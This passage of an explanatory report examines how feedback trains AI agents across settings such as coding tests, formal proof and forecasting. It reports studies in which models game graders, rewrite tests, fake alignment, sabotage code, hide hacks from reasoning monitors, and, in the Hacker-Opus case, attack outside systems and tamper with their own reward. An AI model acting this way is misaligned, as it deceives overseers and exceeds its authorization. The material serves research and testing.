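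Unstable preferences can damage a reward without any obvious sign. In RLHF, a separate reward model usually learns to predict which answer people prefer. Wu trained several of these models on data in which some of the labels were reversed. With 10% of labels reversed, one model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell by only 0.9 points. The difference between its scores for better and worse answers shrank much faster, and halved when about 16% of labels were reversed. For a larger reward model, the difference halved at about 33%.

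Errors on close calls did the most harm. Reversing the 30% of pairs that were hardest to separate nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the easiest 30% left it largely intact. Preferences also seem most likely to be unstable on close calls. Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, yet the reward model's scores for them still rose each time there were more answers to choose from.

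### Which questions users can judge

User feedback still has value. People often know what they want, and for some questions nobody else can know. Even after withdrawing the update, OpenAI wrote that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". User feedback also helped expose the problem within two days. When Cursor trained on its users' reactions, developers kept slightly more of the agent's edits.

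A complaint is usually better evidence than silence. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. Users notice 30 of the errors and give those answers a thumbs-down, along with 10 correct answers they didn't like.

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | 30 | 10 | 40 | 75% |
| No thumbs-down | 70 | 890 | 960 | 7% |

Overall, 10% of answers are wrong, compared with 75% of those that get a thumbs-down, so engineers should read the answers users reject. Answers without a thumbs-down are wrong almost as often as answers overall. As with the fake bug fixes described earlier, an agent trained to avoid thumbs-downs may just learn to make errors that fewer people notice.

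How much to trust a rating depends on what the user would need to know to rate accurately. The table is a practical guide, not a research finding.

| Question | Can the user judge it? | Better or additional evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Was this the tone, length or format I wanted? | Yes, since the user's preference settles it | None needed |
| Did the agent understand my request? | Usually, and at once | The user's next message |
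| Did the agent book the flight or make the program run? | Yes, if the user can see the result | The booking record, or a test |
| Is this fact or calculation right? | Only if the user knows the answer or checks it | A reference, or a second calculation |
| Is this code secure and easy to maintain? | Rarely, even for experienced developers | Tests, a security review, later incidents |
| Is this good advice about my health, money or relationships? | Poorly at the time, because a pleasing answer may feel like a good one | An expert's review, and what happened later |
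| Was the agent as sure as it should have been? | Not from a single answer | Stated confidence against results over many answers |

A customer may rightly give a thumbs-up to a reply for being clear and polite, even though it states the wrong refund deadline. A company that has only this rating should use it to train the agent's manner and get the deadline from the policy document. Asking separately whether the reply was clear and whether it solved the problem would help a little, but the customer won't know the deadline was wrong until the refund fails.

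## Check whether the agent is learning to please its grader

An agent that passes by rewriting a poorly protected test may have learned only that trick, or it may have learned to work out what its grader (the verifier that scores its work) checks for and produce that on any task. Both kinds of agent can earn the same reward in training. Fixing the test stops an agent that learned only the trick, but one that learned to please its grader may exploit the next flaw it finds.

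*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the general habit reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model has some internal picture of its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. Reward hacking is narrower, since a model could learn to always skip difficult tests without any such picture.

If a reward-seeking model believes that its grader rewards honest work, it does honest work, and its scores look like those of a model that does what its developers intended. A commenter in *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a forum discussion, points out that a model that never cheats in training may be robustly honest, or may cheat only when the incentives favor it, and that real deployments offer many such incentives.

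The definitions suggest what evidence would separate the two, although a real agent could have both a trick and a habit.

| Change | If the agent learned one trick | If the agent seeks reward |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers close the flaw | The misconduct stops | It reappears where another flaw pays |
| The agent gets a new type of task | The trick rarely applies | Misconduct appears where the agent can guess how its work is scored |
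| Nothing suggests that anyone is grading | The trick continues | Misconduct becomes rarer |
| The agent comes to believe that the grader wants something else | Little changes | Its behavior follows the new belief |

### Misconduct that spreads from coding tests

Anthropic had already studied in a controlled setting how a model that games its instructions might progress to more serious misbehavior. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied this question in real coding environments from Anthropic's own training. They first gave a model knowledge of possible hacks, through documents or instructions, then trained it by reinforcement learning in environments where those hacks worked.

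The model learned to hack, as expected. It then misbehaved on tests unrelated to passing a coding exercise. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, pretended to share its developers' goals and tried to sabotage research code.

Safety training on ordinary chat conversations only partly corrected this. Afterwards the model behaved well in tests that resembled chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. So a company deciding whether to give an agent access to a terminal can't rely on the agent's good behavior in chats.

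The model's prior knowledge of hacks complicates the result. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that training on documents that discuss a model's tendency to hack, without demonstrating it, can make hacking more or less common. But MacDiarmid and colleagues saw the wider misconduct after the model had learned to hack in training, which suggests that the documents alone were not enough to cause it.

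Three remedies worked in their experiments: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the training instructions tell the model that exploiting the scoring is acceptable, and the developers remove that permission before deployment. The model still learns to hack, but not against its developers' wishes, and it develops much less of the other misconduct.

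A model trained with inoculation prompting may still know how to fake a bug fix and may still do it, which is a problem for anyone who needs working software. Højmark and colleagues call the method a partial remedy and cite later work in which models given common interventions still misbehaved, but only when particular triggers were present. An agent trained with inoculation prompting therefore needs testing under several kinds of instruction, including some that resemble those used in training.

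### Hacker-Opus

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, came closer to a full training run by training a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models at large scale on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. They consider the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible picture of what ordinary training might produce if Anthropic made no serious effort to prevent and detect hacks.

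The researchers tested Hacker-Opus in simulated security exercises, some of them modeled on real incidents. To get the answers, it attacked systems without permission, including those of outside companies. In one exercise, the instructions ruled out any target beyond the exercise, but the model attacked an outside system even after describing it as real. In another, it continued even after reading notes from an earlier agent that had stopped for ethical reasons. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave dangerous advice about biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score.

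The same model appeared to behave well when an evaluation had no clear grader or when misconduct would not have earned a high reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the task at hand. They warn in their post that ordinary alignment audits would hardly reveal the problem.

The checkpoint (saved version of the model) from which training began never made an unauthorized attack. The hackable environments are therefore the likely cause, but this comparison can't separate the effect of hacking from the other effects of a long training run. A stricter test would train the same checkpoint for as long on environments without known flaws. And because the researchers chose the environments for their flaws, a company can't use the study to estimate how often ordinary training produces such a model. Qi and colleagues conclude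 only tentatively that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for the real incidents.

Both Anthropic studies found that hacking can spread well beyond the tasks where a model learned it, and that a model can pass a conversational audit and still be dangerous with tools. But the kind of misbehavior that spread was different in each study. The earlier model did harm that brought it no reward, as in the sabotage, while Hacker-Opus misbehaved where it could gain from it.

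The starting points may explain the difference. MacDiarmid and colleagues began with a pretrained model, which had learned mainly from human writing, where people who cheat often have other vices. Training it to cheat might strengthen those vices too, which would also explain why inoculation prompting works. A model that has already learned to behave well, then trains for a long time in 80 hackable environments, might instead learn more precisely when cheating is rewarded. This explanation is speculative, and testing it would require starting both kinds of training from the same model.

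This difference affects which tests a company needs. Questions about goals or requests for harmful help may expose a model of the earlier kind. To expose a model like Hacker-Opus, a test has to include something that looks like a grader and a way to score higher by misbehaving.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Hacker-Opus's training was extreme. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, looked for the same behavior in a production model, OpenAI's o3. They used checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

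A researcher could simply tell the model in its instructions what the grader wants and see whether it obeys. But a capable model may recognize the setup as a test. One model in the study chose the users' preference over the grader's on the ground that graders would reward that choice. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through training:

1. They wrote two opposite accounts of the world. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and in the other, the preferences are reversed.
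2. A language model expanded each account into thousands of documents, such as articles, memos and transcripts. The documents describe what each party wants and never show an AI acting on it.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
4. Both copies did the same tasks, and the researchers compared their behavior.

The opposing party is essential. If a model hears only that graders like a certain coding style, it may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. With the two in conflict, the measure for a behavior $f$ is

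$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{other wants not-}f) - R(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{other wants } f)$$

where $R$ is how often the model does $f$. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and then finds that it can finish the job only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

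| Checkpoint of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents. The belief that the grader wanted honesty changed its behavior, so the same model looks honest or deceitful depending on what it thinks will score well. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often in both conditions than before it read the documents, probably because they made honesty more prominent. On a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, the gap between conditions was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

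The researchers also tested preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They trained 36 versions of each of four o3 checkpoints and ran them on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew during training, though the increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the others. The model's choices in conflicts between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little, so it had not become more obedient to authority in general.

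Training on hacks also widened the gap. Redwood Research, another safety organization, supplied two models that had learned to edit their tests instead of solving coding problems. When the models chose between two equivalent ways of building a list in Python, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned. This is fairly direct evidence that learning a hack can make a model more sensitive to the grader in general, although the size of the effect clearly varies between models.

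The method also needs to be checked against a known case. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and the measure identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations, but the original model had already leaned that way.

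The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. Olmo's training may not have produced the habit, or the model may not have absorbed the new beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times and warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

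An agent's habits may also come from training that precedes reinforcement learning. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an informal update from Google DeepMind, traces most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples. The update limits this finding to Gemini. A company that trains its own agent should also test the model it started from, or it may blame its feedback for a habit the model already had.

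### Why more varied training may not prevent the habit

Developers often hope that varied environments will prevent bad habits, which is reasonable for narrow tricks. Exploiting the planted verifier error that accepted any answer containing one word, for example, will probably fail in the next environment. Variety is less likely to prevent reward-seeking, because it can earn reward in every environment that has a grader.

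An equation from evolutionary biology shows how such a trait spreads. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to training. When each output's trait score stays fixed, one update changes the average level of the trait, $T$, by

$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \text{Cov}(\omega_t, s)$$

Here $s$ is how strongly an output shows the trait, and $\omega_t$ is the factor by which the update multiplies that output's probability. The trait becomes more common if outputs that show it gain probability faster than the rest.

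Suppose an agent reasons about its grader in 10% of attempts. Those attempts pass 60% of the time and the others 40%, so the overall pass rate is 42%. If an update multiplies the probability of each kind of attempt in proportion to its pass rate, the share that reasons about the grader rises to 0.10 × 0.60 / 0.42, or 14.3%. The increase, 0.043, is the covariance. After ten such updates the share is 86.5%. Real updates are smaller and less regular, but whether the share rises or falls still depends on the covariance.

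As with the planted errors, a trait can spread without causing the passes if it accompanies whatever earns the reward, such as extra care. The paper calls this hitchhiking. It reports that a trait's initial correlation with reward is associated with whether the trait later increases or decreases. A company can therefore look for such correlations in a sample of attempts before training on them.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, provides a broader framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

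A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates divided equally among the environments. Each environment has its own trick, which starts with a weight of 0.1, while a general strategy of reasoning about the grader starts at 0.0001. An update in any environment multiplies both the weight of that environment's trick and the weight of the general strategy by 1.01.

| Number of environments | Updates that strengthen each trick | Final weight of each trick | Final weight of the general strategy |
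|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.27 | 2.1 |

The agent ends up relying on the tricks when it trains in two environments. With ten, it practices each trick too little, and the strategy that was a thousand times rarer at the start becomes more common than any of them.

*Physics of RL* works out a more careful toy model and finds the same trade-off. However unlikely reward-seeking is at the start, enough variety lets it dominate by the end. A comment on the post adds that reward-seeking loses its advantage as a general strategy if what the model learns about one grader doesn't carry over to graders in other environments.

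Neither calculation includes honest work, which is also a strategy that applies everywhere. When verifiers are accurate, a model that does the task and a model that seeks reward by doing the task earn the same score, so variety doesn't favor either. When verifiers have flaws, reward-seeking earns more, and a wider collection of flawed environments gives the model more practice at it. Adding environments with unchecked verifiers could therefore replace many small tricks with a general habit of seeking reward. However, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favor, and describes it as far from certain that any of them will arise.

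### A penalty that changed what the model wrote

If an agent writes out its reasoning, developers can read it for signs of this habit. Google has described a small training run, separate from any production model, that accidentally penalized the reasoning itself. The grader could see the model's reasoning, so a penalty meant for shortcuts fell on the reasoning too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

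Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions that are associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have become about four times as common, but anyone who tracked only the vocabulary would have reported a large improvement.

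In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is probably why the agent stopped mentioning it. The evidence that hacking itself increased is less direct, because the 26% figure is based on features that tend to accompany hacks.

The penalty changed what the model reported but not what it did. The same thing can happen when graders have no access to a model's reasoning. If a company marks down a support agent whenever its case notes admit that it skipped an identity check, the agent can raise its score by doing the check or by leaving out the admission. The grading favors doing the check only if it uses a record of the check made by other software.

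Even without such a penalty, an agent's written reasoning doesn't always show whether it is trying to please its grader. In Højmark and colleagues' tests for reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted on it in 39% to 42%. They also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the task nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

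### How to test an agent for the habit

Begin by comparing the reward with an independent measure during training. The measure should differ from the verifier in kind, and training must never use it. Suppose a coding agent's results look like this:

| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the training tests | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| Passes an engineer's review | 48% | 60% | 61% |

The difference grows from 2 points to 24, so most of the later gain is not real. The next step is to find out which tasks produce the excess. If nearly all of it comes from one family of tasks, the likely cause is a flaw in those tests, which the engineers can repair before running the same agent again. If the agent then starts exploiting flaws elsewhere, it has probably developed a general habit of doing so, but if it returns to ordinary work, it probably learned only how to exploit those tests.

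A small difference doesn't rule out reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking agent still does good work when a good verifier leaves it little to gain from cheating. The company therefore also needs tasks that the agent can pass only by cheating.

To check whether an agent is learning to please its grader, *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives it coding tasks whose tests contradict their descriptions. A description might ask for prices to be rounded up while the tests require them to be rounded down. An honest agent reports the contradiction. An agent that passes the tests has put the score above the instructions, so reviewers don't have to judge its motives or read its reasoning.

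Current models often fail such tests. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model hacked 37.5% of impossible coding problems in one condition and 20.0% in another, the lowest rates among the models compared. A company should therefore expect some failures from any agent it buys, and pay most attention to whether the failure rate rises as the agent learns from its work.

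The instructions should tell the agent that the description takes priority over the tests and that it may stop and report a problem. Otherwise, an agent might pass the tests because it reasonably guessed that the description was mistaken. The set should also include solvable tasks, because an agent that always reports a contradiction would get a perfect score on the impossible ones. Cursor's Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, which shows how easily an agent could learn to report contradictions everywhere.

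The last comparison gives the agent the same tempting tasks with and without signs of a grader. One version mentions scores and automatic checks, and the other presents the task as a colleague's ordinary request. The tools, files and tests stay the same, since removing the tests would also make the work harder. Suppose reviewers find these rates of misconduct in 200 runs of each kind:

| | Grader visible | No sign of a grader |
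|---|---|---|
| Before the agent learned from the setting | 2 runs (1%) | 2 runs (1%) |
| After | 30 runs (15%) | 4 runs (2%) |

An audit without a visible grader would have found an increase from 1% to 2%, which could easily be chance. With a visible grader, the increase is 14 percentage points. Without the earlier version of the agent for comparison, the company couldn't tell whether its own feedback had taught the habit.

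A third version can state that the grader rewards an honest report of failure. If misconduct then falls sharply, the agent's honesty depends on what it expects the grader to reward. If misconduct doesn't change, the result is less informative, because the agent may not have believed the statement or may have recognized a test, as some of Højmark and colleagues' models did. A company that can train the model could instead use their document method, after trying it on a model whose preferences it already knows.

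All of these tests should run on copies isolated from real systems, given what Hacker-Opus did in simulation to obtain an answer key. Reviewers should count misconduct from a log of the agent's commands and file changes, recorded by software the agent can't edit.

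## How common deployment settings compare

An agent is most likely to correct its errors in formal proof, in forecasting events that clearly happen or don't, and in coding against strong tests. Its errors are most likely to become entrenched in customer service where a customer's silence counts as success, and in open-ended advice where readers' approval is the reward. Code in production, practice networks for security testing, and whole businesses fall in between. An agent can learn valuable lessons in these settings, but only if someone traces the outcomes back to its actions.

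Agents normally develop fractionated expertise, because each setting gives good feedback on some parts of the job and little on others. A coding agent, for example, can learn to correct its syntax errors but keep repeating poor design choices in the same project.

In the table, (M) marks a rating based on an experiment, an audit or field measurements, including those described earlier. The other ratings are inferences from how each setting works.

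| Setting | Accuracy | Delay | Coverage | Agent's influence over the feedback | Is confidence scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Very high for the formal statement, lower for the intended theorem (M) | Seconds to minutes | Every attempt | Low if someone else writes the statement, high if the agent does | No |
| Code judged by tests | Good for tested behavior, poor for design (M) | Minutes | Every run, but only the cases in the tests | High if it can edit the tests or exploit a common flaw (M) | Rarely (M) |
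| Code maintained in production | Mixed, since fixes and reverts have many causes (M) | Days to months (M) | Only faults that someone notices and traces | Moderate, since agents often maintain their own code (M) | No |
| Security testing on practice networks | High for whether the agent got in | Minutes to hours | Every attempt, but rarely alarms or damage | High if it can reach the scoring system (M) | No |
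| Forecasting with resolved outcomes | High when the question is clear | Days to months, or none when training on past events | Every question, but the questions may be unrepresentative (M) | Usually very low | Yes (M) |
| Customer service | Low for "resolved", higher for company records | Minutes for a reaction, weeks for a failed refund | Poor for customers who give up | High | Rarely |
| Running a business | Profit is accurate but says little about single decisions (M) | Weeks to months (M) | Only the choices made, without lost sales (M) | High (M) | No |
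| Open-ended advice or research | Low when readers can't check the answer (M) | Seconds for approval, years or never for the outcome | Poor | High (M) | Rarely |

### Formal proof

In formal proof, the agent writes mathematics in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A proof with a gap fails, so the agent learns to find and close gaps in its reasoning. Current systems do this well. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) translates the main results of 50 recent research papers into Lean, and within seven weeks of its release AI systems had produced accepted proofs for 40 of them.

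The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches the theorem the mathematician intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as an interval that includes its endpoints) attains its maximum. One plausible translation omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, which makes the statement false. Another weakens the conclusion to say only that for every point $y$ there is a point $x$ where the function is at least as large as it is at $y$. This is trivially true because $x$ can be $y$ itself, so an agent could prove it in one line and get full credit.

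Such mistakes survive careful work. Browning and colleagues wrote their 50 statements by hand over ten months and reviewed each one, but later audits by AI models still found translation mistakes in 11. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself lacked a necessary assumption. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports a larger audit, which ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, including false alarms and repeats of the same problem. A computer could certify 398 of them as real flaws, and half of those came from one bad practice in a single collection.

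A flawed problem statement can mislead training by being impossible to prove or too easy. If it is impossible to prove, even a good agent gets only failures. Two provers solved none of 20 such problems, but after Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Problem 124, from the list of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, was too easy as stated. An AI system called Aristotle solved it by proving a weaker statement than Erdős intended, and nobody had noticed the mistranslation until then.

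Formal proof is an excellent setting for learning to prove a given statement but a poor one for learning to state the right theorem. A flaw confined to one task probably teaches an agent little, as with a gap in a single test suite. The danger is greater when the agent writes the statement as well as the proof, because it can then earn reward on any task by mistranslating the problem into something easier to prove. Flaws in the checking software are dangerous for the same reason. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug that let a theorem through without a real check.

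### Code judged by tests

Tests quickly teach a coding agent to fix crashes and wrong outputs, as long as errors in the tests don't follow a pattern that the agent can exploit. The tests contain almost no information about whether the code will be easy to change.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do worse when they build on agent-written code instead of human code. They removed working functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them, keeping only rewrites that passed the same tests as the human originals. An agent then made the project's next change, starting from either the human code or the rewrite. Across four models and four sets of tasks, agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Subtle changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors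 predicted the difference better than standard measures of complexity, which mostly failed to explain it.

Each comparison used one run per task, and the models may have seen the public human code during training, which would have made it easier to build on. The experiment also can't show that training on tests caused the weakness. But both versions had passed the same tests, so a reward based on those tests would have been the same for both.

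Small weaknesses can build up when an agent keeps extending its own work. In Orlanski, Roy and colleagues' *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents built 36 programs in stages, adding features without seeing the tests. In 77% of runs, more of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. Telling the agents to write clean code improved their initial code but didn't slow its decline. Newer models do only slightly better overall. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra passed every test, old and new, at 16.3% of stages, compared with 14.8% for the older GPT-5.5.

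A company could reward clean code as well, but a quality score used alone is also flawed. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, describes a model that learned to write empty code or comments, because an automatic analyzer finds no faults in an empty program.

### Code maintained in production

Production provides evidence about design that tests don't, but this evidence is difficult to interpret. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) tracked merged changes in public projects for 90 days and counted how many were reverted, or undone. Projects reverted 11.5% of changes by humans, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin. The rates for three other agents were close to the human rate.

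These figures are a poor guide to which product writes better code today, because the changes date from December 2024 to July 2025. Developers also chose which agent got each task, so Codex may have received easier work. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages attached to later changes in the same file, so the count misses faulty code that someone rewrote without saying so in the message.

Later data suggest a difference that reverts might not show. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines in 182 projects until May 2026. People and agents changed agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones, but changed them to fix bugs at a 49% higher rate (95% confidence interval: 5% to 112%). Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. A reward for code that survives unchanged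 would not have reflected this difference, because the overall rates of change were similar.

The finding is still uncertain. Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data and found that the result depended on how researchers decided which changes were corrections. Keyword rules agreed with human labels much less than language models did. Xia and Miller used keyword rules first and a language model for unclear cases, but their labels closely matched a person's on a sample of 100.

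Decisions made before merging are also noisy. Research cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that only 35.7% of agents' rejected pull requests were clear failures by the agent. A project may reject good work because it no longer wants the feature, so a company that trains on every rejection as a failure will discourage some good work. Missing reviews are a problem too. In Xia and Miller's data, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of changes merged without review was associated with about 6% more later changes to agent-written code, relative to human-written code. This is only a correlation, but skipping review also removes the earliest chance to correct a change.

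An agent that learns from bug fixes carefully traced to the original faulty code can discover which of its habits cause problems months later. If it is rewarded for how long its code remains unchanged, it may learn to write code that people are afraid to change. It could also raise its score by leaving its own mistakes uncorrected, since agents made nearly half of the later changes to agent-written lines in Xia and Miller's study.

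### Security testing on practice networks

A practice network is a set of computers built for an agent to attack, usually with a hidden file or password that proves it got in. Companies use them to prepare agents to look for weaknesses in real systems with the owner's permission. Success is easy to verify and a failed attempt harms nobody, so the agent can learn to try another route when one fails. This is mostly an inference from how success is checked, because the research described here didn't compare agents before and after they learned from such networks.

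Many practice networks lack the defenders that real networks have. Suppose a noisy method works 80% of the time but sets off an alarm 90% of the time, while a quiet one works 60% of the time and sets off an alarm 10% of the time. On a network without defenders, training favors the noisy method. On a defended network where an alarm ends the attempt, the noisy method succeeds 8% of the time and the quiet one 54%, assuming alarms are unrelated to whether a method works.

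Practice can also teach the agent to stop too early, because the score usually depends on finding one way in, while a client wants to know about every serious weakness. A more dangerous error is to treat any route to the hidden file as fair, as Hacker-Opus did when it attacked outside systems. Practice would reward this too if the score depended only on getting the file.

### Forecasting with resolved outcomes

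Forecasting is the only one of the eight settings that routinely scores an agent's confidence. The agent gives a probability for an event, and the Brier score, calculated once the outcome is known, rewards honest probabilities. Because a forecaster can't choose the outcome, the score works without the extra reward for correctness that Damani and colleagues added.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained the model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from the news, using only articles published before each forecast. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model had given to what actually happened:

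$$R = \begin{cases} \ln p & \text{if the event happened} \\ \ln(1-p) & \text{if it did not} \end{cases}$$

A forecast of 70% for an event that doesn't happen scores −1.2, and a forecast of 99% scores −4.6, so the scoring penalizes overconfidence heavily. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104 and its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 (lower is better for both). The trained model also beat one about seven times its size, which scored 0.211. The researchers' company sells this kind of training data, but it didn't write the Metaculus questions.

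A better-calibrated agent doesn't always make useful forecasts. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained an agent to search for its own evidence on 2,113 questions from the betting site Polymarket. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, although the untrained version had submitted forecasts for only 79% of the questions. The trained agent's Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.250, and the market's prices scored 0.189. Despite its better calibration, the agent wasn't very good at separating likely events from unlikely ones.

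One of its forecasts shows how a good score can reinforce bad research. In a question dated June 2026, the trained agent had to forecast whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. It searched for positions from the 2024 campaign and reasoned partly as if that election had not happened yet. It gave the meeting a 20% chance. The question resolved to "No", so the forecast earned an excellent Brier score of 0.04.

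Luck of this kind should average out over many questions, but a bias in how the questions were chosen won't. In a sample of 500 questions used by *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), only 15% resolved to "Yes". A forecaster that always said 15% would have been perfectly calibrated on them, with a Brier score of 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.13. Questions generated from news articles can have the opposite bias. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that they favor things that happened, so a model can learn to say "Yes" to oddly specific events. An agent trained on either kind of question is likely to carry the habit it learned there into a setting where it is wrong.

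The recorded outcomes can also be wrong. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes AI systems that incorrectly settled an obscure question about US sanctions because a search hadn't shown that the event occurred. This systematic error would teach a forecaster to expect nothing to happen in poorly reported matters.

Training on past events avoids the wait for results, but the model's earlier training data may already include the outcomes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) flagged 27.1% of 568 questions as probably leaked because three models all answered them correctly with near certainty, though some of those questions may have been easy. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends testing on questions that were still open during training, which rules out leaked outcomes. Turtel and colleagues used events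 from after their model's knowledge cutoff, but they didn't test an agent that kept learning from its forecasts while in use.

### Customer service

A support conversation can count as "resolved" if the customer confirms it, the agent closes it, or the customer doesn't write again within a set time. Only the customer's confirmation is direct evidence that they were satisfied.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations and solves the customer's problem in 600 of them. Of the other 400 customers, 150 reach a person and 250 give up. If the company counts every conversation that doesn't reach a person as resolved, it reports a resolution rate of 85%, when the true rate is 60%. If the agent then learns to make a person harder to reach, so that only 50 customers get through and 350 give up, the reported rate rises to 95% while the true rate is still 60%.

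A waiting period catches some of these failures, but not those that appear after it ends. A seven-day window, for example, would miss a missing refund that the customer notices after two weeks. A waiting period can also miss a failure when the customer phones instead of writing, because the records may show the call as a new case.

Customer service can teach an agent to understand requests and to follow procedures whose results the company can check, such as changing a delivery address. The error it is most likely to entrench is getting rid of customers instead of helping them. This risk follows from how the agent's performance is measured, but how often real agents develop the habit is unknown.

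### Running a business

Profit is difficult to raise with a narrow trick because it includes costs that a narrower metric would leave out. An agent can therefore learn from it to be consistent, as happened in SMB Bench. But the accounts record only what happened under the agent's own decisions, so when small orders cause low sales, the low sales can seem to justify ordering little.

The period over which the company measures profit also affects what the agent learns. An agent judged each quarter can do well by postponing maintenance or running down its stock, which shifts the cost to the next quarter. Unless the reward also covers that later quarter, the agent is likely to learn that cutting such spending is good management.

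### Open-ended advice and research

The feedback on advice and research depends on the task. A research agent that predicts the result of an experiment and then runs the experiment gets feedback much like a forecaster's, as long as it can't choose which results to report. An agent that writes a literature review or advises someone to change careers usually gets only a reader's opinion.

Readers can teach an agent what they wanted to know, how much detail to give and which tone to use. They are also likely to entrench claims that merely sound right, since training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing. Expert reviewers help but also miss errors. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which tested translations of textbook mathematics into the proof checker Lean, most of the human reviewers accepted at least three statements that Lean then showed to be unfaithful. Most advice can't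 be checked by a program like Lean, so similar errors would stay hidden.

### The dispute over learning from experience

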